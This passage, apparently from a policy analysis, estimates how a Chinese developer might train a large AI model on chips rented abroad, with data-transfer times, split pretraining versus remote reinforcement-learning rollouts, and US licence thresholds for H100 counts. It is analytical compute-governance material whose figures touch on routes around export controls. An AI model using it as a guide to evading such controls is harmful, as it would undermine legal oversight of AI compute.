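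Training wholly abroad avoids both the compute multiplier and the need for a fast link to China. At 4 bytes per token, the training text is 120 terabytes. A 10 Gbps link could carry it in 27 hours and send the finished model back in less than half an hour. The developer could also send the text on hard drives, as the company in the Malaysian case did.

Neither arrangement avoids the US licence requirement. If the rented chips are H100s, 4,000 of them would have about five times the processing power allowed without a licence, and 8,000 would have about ten times. A split run would also send the unfinished model out of China repeatedly, which China's draft export controls may restrict.

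Another option is to pretrain at home and use the rented chips only to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. This requires the least extrapolation in model size, because Cursor has already done it with a 1.04-trillion-parameter model, generating attempts at sites on two continents. If a typical update changes 1 percent of the parameters, it would be about 20 gigabytes and take 16 seconds to send at 10 Gbps. Ruan and colleagues found that processing speed fell 1 to 9 percent between the United States and Canada, though they tested much smaller models.

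The drawback is that reinforcement learning starts after pretraining, so the rented chips can't shorten the 48 days the home site needs for pretraining. If reinforcement learning took 6 days with all 8,000 chips, half generating attempts and half updating the model, the whole project would take 54 days, compared with 33 if the developer also split pretraining. If reinforcement learning took 24 days, the totals would be 72 and 51 days. Splitting pretraining would save three weeks in either case, but the developer would give up 48 days of other work on the rented chips, such as experiments or reinforcement learning for an earlier model.
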